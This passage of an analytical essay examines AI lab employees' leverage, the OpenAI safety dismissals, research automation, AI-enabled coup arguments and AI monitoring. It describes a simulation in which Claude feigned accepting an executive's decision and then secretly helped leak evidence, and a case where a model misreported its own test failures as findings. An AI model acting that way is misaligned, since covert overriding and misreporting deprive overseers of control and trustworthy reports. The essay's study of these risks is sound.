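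The sums involved help explain why staff could win. At the $5 million per person used earlier for hard-to-replace researchers, five departures would have cost OpenAI $25 million, the same amount as the donation. The comparison is inexact because Brockman and his wife were to pay for the donation, while OpenAI would have paid for the departures. Still, no customer was waiting for the $25 million, as the Pentagon was for Google's models, and nobody would retaliate if Brockman kept it.

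The effect on the elections was probably small. The super PAC had already spent tens of millions of dollars, and the vote was less than five weeks away. It also had other rich supporters, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and money is far easier to replace than a team of researchers. The staff got their president, Brockman, to stop paying to defeat the kind of regulation that many of them supported, but nothing prevents him from donating again before the next election.

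### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, a day after news of Brockman's reversal, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager. According to a letter the three wrote after their dismissal, she had coined the term "pacing", which the July signatories used.

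The inquiry that led to the dismissals began with a story The Information published on 1 September about Astra, then OpenAI's new model. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Astra's design reportedly improved its performance but made this reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

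In September, OpenAI's security team called the three to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. As Constantin describes, the team found that chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had been set to delete messages automatically. The company suspected that the three had told him about the internal design of its models.

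By their own accounts, each of them heard a different reason for the dismissal:

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
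| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked |

In their four-page letter, published on 8 October, they also denied being the source of the article about Astra. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honour its promise to give outside evaluators access, and continue to let its safety researchers talk to people outside the company. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they reported that current employees were "afraid to speak". Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

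OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company gave NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

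Nobody outside the company can fully check either account, partly because the messages have disappeared. People who work on security often delete messages automatically as a precaution, so the deletion is not evidence of a leak, but it prevents the three from showing what they wrote. OpenAI had reason to be nervous because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But if it had a strong case against the three employees, it could have told each of them in writing what they had done. Korbak says it gave him no such explanation.

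Their contact with outsiders was partly authorised, which makes the dispute harder to judge. OpenAI had invited researchers from METR and Redwood to study internal records of the break-in. Someone at OpenAI had to explain those records to them, and it may not have been obvious which explanations were authorised. California's SB 53 would not clearly have protected these conversations, because neither METR nor Redwood is among the recipients it covers.

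OpenAI can easily replace three employees. The greater harm may be to the work of the outside evaluators whom Altman had promised, less than three weeks earlier, to admit. Evaluators can study only what they know exists, and an employee usually tells them which records to ask for. If employees think that a frank conversation with METR could end their careers, evaluators may learn much less, even with all the access they were promised.

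On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. Their party was in the minority, so they could not force the company to reply. Much of the letter drew on press reports, so it added political pressure but little new information.

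The lawmakers also noted that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times, which the lawmakers cited, executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The employees had raised the problem internally, as companies recommend, and had correctly identified where the danger was.

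On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system, when run on a replay of the break-in, had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Replays overstate how well a detector works, because its designers already know what kind of attack to look for. Even so, the result suggests that better monitoring of the kind the two employees wanted might have prevented the incident that started the dispute.

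### How much influence the researchers have

Curi describes these events as a rebellion by a small number of elite researchers. She writes that any agreement the companies reach with the government or each other will also have to satisfy their leading scientists. This would make the scientists similar to the veto player described in Belfield's appendix. An OpenAI investor told her that AI companies' chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep the best researchers.

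The description fits some researchers better than others. OpenAI dismissed safety staff in October even though it said it valued their work. The researchers Curi has in mind are among the most sought-after scientists in the world, with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars and employers who let them argue freely on social media. Executives have good reason to avoid a public quarrel with them even before they threaten to resign. This influence is hard to document, and both researchers and journalists have an incentive to exaggerate it.

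Complaints from Washington are useful evidence of employees' influence because the people making them have little reason to flatter the staff. Officials complained to Curi that AI companies opposed regulation at one moment and supported it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, although its executives themselves had made the original refusal in February. However, a disappointed negotiator may blame the staff for a position that executives privately share, and a White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an excellent partner.

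The pacing campaign is better designed to prevent substitution than any earlier protest by AI employees. Refusals over Maven and the Pentagon's terms had mostly moved the work to other companies. The July signatories came from four competing companies and asked for rules that would bind all four, and eventually companies abroad. If they succeeded, no competitor could simply take over the work that one company had slowed.

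But that design also makes them dependent on governments. Employees can delay a product or embarrass a president on their own, but an international system for verifying training runs needs officials, money and China's cooperation. Without such a system, each company can endorse pacing in principle and keep building, since it can truthfully say that slowing down alone would achieve little.

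## What automated AI research does to staff leverage

The employees who signed the July letter worried that AI would soon take over the research that produces new AI, which is work they could otherwise threaten to withhold. Much of employees' leverage in earlier protests came from being hard to replace. A company that can use AI agents instead has less reason to listen to its employees, whatever they object to.

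### The argument from AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and ordinary workers whose cooperation has always been needed to seize or abuse political power. Those people could refuse to cooperate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario inside an AI company, where an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and use it to gain power for themselves.

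The argument has four premises:

1. People who seize or abuse power need many others to cooperate, and refusals sometimes stop them.
2. AI systems will be able to do the work of those who refuse.
3. The systems will obey orders that people would have refused.
4. A small group will control the systems.

History supports the claim about cooperation, though leaders have often secured it easily. The plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991 gave up within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. But the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Refusal by tech workers has had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff in 2023, but the Pentagon soon found other engineers for Project Maven. Losing human refusal as a check would still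 matter, even though it has been unreliable.

It is less clear that a small group could control the AI by itself, because the systems also need chips, data centres and people to run them. Some insiders do have access that others lack. Even the outside evaluators who examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 could not freely use its unreleased models. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do while making its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. OpenAI depended similarly on Microsoft's data centres in 2023. Leaders who no longer need thousands of employees may therefore still need a few suppliers, who could also refuse.

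Anthropic's own tests of Claude indicate that it is also uncertain whether AI would obey. But an executive who only wants to continue a disputed contract needs much less help than someone planning a coup. AI would only have to do enough of the work that the objectors leave undone, and there is now some evidence on how much that is.

### How much of the research Claude does

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a revised securities filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

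These figures greatly overstate how much of the research Claude has taken over. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time coding and half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every experiment needs both, even instant coding would only double the number of experiments. The 45-fold increase in code probably includes a great deal that engineers would not have bothered to write before.

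IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built a separate measure of AI's role in its research. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks. A separate Claude model then rated AI's part in each on a six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy.

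By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing "large chunks" under close direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

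The increase from under 1% to 26% may have been more gradual than it looks. A task counts only once Claude does most of it, so if Claude's share of many tasks rose from 45% to 55%, they would all start counting at once. The ratings also came from Claude models, which Anthropic sells, so an outside check would be useful.

METR spent 11 weeks assessing the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders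 cannot fully check the result, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Research also requires judgement about what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People were presumably most likely to choose badly at these points, so the test doesn't show that Claude could direct a whole project.

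The research group Epoch AI got much less impressive results when it tested models on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

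Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including the two that led its overall capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. However, Epoch had dropped a chart-making task because an earlier Claude model usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing tasks that models can already do biases the test toward tasks they fail.

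The findings from Anthropic and Epoch are compatible because Anthropic measured how much of a task Claude does, while Epoch asked whether the result was good enough to use without correction. An AI model may do most of a task and still leave a mistake that only an experienced person would notice. If experienced people stopped work, the effect would depend largely on this gap between doing most of a task and producing work that needs no correction.

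### If 30% of the staff stop work

Suppose 30% of a company's research staff stop work, and AI can independently do a proportion *a* of what they normally do. If *s* is the proportion of staff who stop, then:

*fall in output = s × (1 − a)*

If AI can do 26% of the work, a walkout by 30% of the staff cuts output by 30% × 74%, or about 22%. If AI can do 90%, the same walkout cuts output by only 3%, and even a walkout by the entire staff would cut it by 10%. In the bargaining inequality, the costs of delay and of replacing people would both shrink, so management could keep projects that it would once have given up.

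If a person has to review everything the AI produces, a company that loses 30% of its reviewers can approve 30% fewer results. Its output falls by 30% even if AI does all the rest of the work.

At today's laboratories, it is more accurate to assume that AI's work needs human review than that AI can work independently. Anthropic's 26% is work that Claude leads under supervision, and none of the work measured on the same scale is fully autonomous. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of its models' results if an employee had submitted it. A strike by 30% of researchers would therefore probably reduce a company's output by closer to 30% than 22%, at least once unreviewed work began to pile up.

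The remaining staff could make up some of the loss by supervising more agents each. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, an average of between five and six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. If 30% of employees stopped work, the average would rise to about eight. Many employees do not supervise research agents, so the burden would fall on fewer people.

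If reviewers went on strike, executives could also settle for less review. People at Anthropic already see only a tiny part of what its agents do. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination and send around 50 of them to a person. These checks are for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, but they show how a company can limit human review to a small number of cases. A safety researcher who stopped work to slow a model down could end up with one that fewer people had examined.

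Faster research also changes how much progress a company loses in a stoppage. Before automation, a company would have lost roughly nine days' progress if 30% of its staff had stopped work for a month. If research now moves twice as fast and AI independently does 26% of the strikers' work, the same stoppage loses 22% of the month's progress, or about 13 days' progress at the old pace. A company whose rivals are moving equally fast would have more to fear from the strike than before, even though a smaller percentage of its work would stop.

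This calculation depends heavily on the speed-up. At the low end of METR's range, 1.1 times the old pace, the strike would prevent only about seven days of progress. At 90% automation, research would have to move ten times as fast for the strike to prevent the original nine days of progress. Partial automation may therefore preserve or increase employees' leverage, but near-complete automation would remove most of it unless progress became extraordinarily fast.

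### A smaller staff that knows more

Anthropic has described two possible futures for AI research. In one, people still set the direction of research, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the other, AI systems build their own successors, and only computing power limits the pace, as The Decoder reports. Each employee could have a great deal of leverage in the first future, but employees would have almost no labour to withhold in the second.

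Someone who directs hundreds of agents may understand a whole project, whereas an engineer in a large team knows only one part of it. If that person leaves, the company loses its knowledge of which approaches failed and which results to distrust. A group of 100 can also organise more easily than a group of 10,000, because its members can all talk to each other and don't have to guess how many colleagues would join. In 2018, nine influential engineers made Google postpone a security feature for military customers.

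A small staff has disadvantages too. Managers can choose 100 people for their loyalty and pay each of them enough to make leaving very expensive. A smaller staff also has fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance of exposure is almost 100% if 1,000 people know, 63% if 100 know, and about 10% if ten know. Each of the ten would have to be about ten times as likely to speak out to give the public the same protection as 100 people. They might know more than anyone in the larger group, but management could also identify more easily who had talked.

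Employees' knowledge may nevertheless become more valuable to outsiders as AI does more of the work. METR needed interviews as well as data to judge what was happening at Anthropic, and the public could not see most of METR's key evidence. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, told Steinhorn that AI regulation could not succeed unless workers had the power to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else.

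The organisers of the DeepMind union drive think the time to unionise is now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers as well. The drive has some urgency if automation is as close as several observers think. Anthropic called a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation from METR's results puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

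Employees who still have leverage can use it to win rights that will outlast it, but some would last better than others. An individual right to refuse military work, which the DeepMind staff want, loses its force once a manager can give the same work to an AI agent. A right to see safety results, or a rule that several named people must approve a release, would keep its value because neither depends on the company needing anyone's labour. Statutory union recognition alone would not secure access to safety results or the approval rule, because it covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holiday.

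Liguori was more optimistic about strikes, arguing that companies could not withstand one by the people who work on Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT because those systems need continuous maintenance. That may be true now, but Epoch found that models do best at well-defined work, and routine maintenance is fairly well defined. The people who do it may well lose their leverage before the people who decide what to research. Strikes would give employers another reason to automate the work sooner.

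Organising may also spread for reasons closer to the argument about coups. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were becoming more open to organising, partly because they were concerned about corporate governance that would centralise power. This account is secondhand, and the same employee thought Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to Dario Amodei.

### AI systems as objectors

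If AI takes over work that people might have refused to do, it could perhaps refuse some of that work too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes one such case, a simulation in which Anthropic researchers placed Claude in a fictional safety team, told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and let it find signs that a forthcoming model had failed a safety test. Claude raised the matter with a fictional Amodei, who decided to go ahead. Claude told him that it respected his decision, then helped a junior employee leak the evidence.

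Maury Shenk, the head of an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how often Claude would do this in a real company, but it weakens the premise that AI will reliably obey orders that people would have refused.

The argument about coups also supports designing AI systems to refuse some orders. Human refusal has sometimes prevented disaster, and that check disappears if soldiers, officials or researchers are replaced by AI agents that do anything their owners ask. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups. Agents have no visa or shares to lose by refusing, and a manager cannot get round one copy's refusal by asking another copy of the same model, as managers have often done with people.

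That uniformity is also dangerous, because every copy could make the same mistake. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If they made one false accusation of wrongdoing in every ten million decisions, that would be over 100 a month. Someone could also feed an agent forged evidence to make it expose a company's secrets. Aengus Lynch, who led the simulation research, called the result "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for the leak. An AI model that secretly overrides people for good reasons would also make it harder to recognise one that does so for bad reasons.

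These objections apply much more strongly to secret action than to open refusal. An agent that declines a task and explains why leaves the decision with people, who can correct the agent if it is wrong. The same is true of an agent that reports a concern to someone its developer has designated, though the report may achieve nothing if that person is the executive responsible for the problem.

AI models that can refuse work would not independently check a company's leaders as long as those leaders control the training. Google's management could delete its weapons pledge from a web page, and a developer could retrain a model to stop refusing. An employee who opposes such a change can resign or tell the public about it, but a retrained model would do the work. Rules for AI refusal could constrain executives only if people outside their control could inspect the training and object when it changed.
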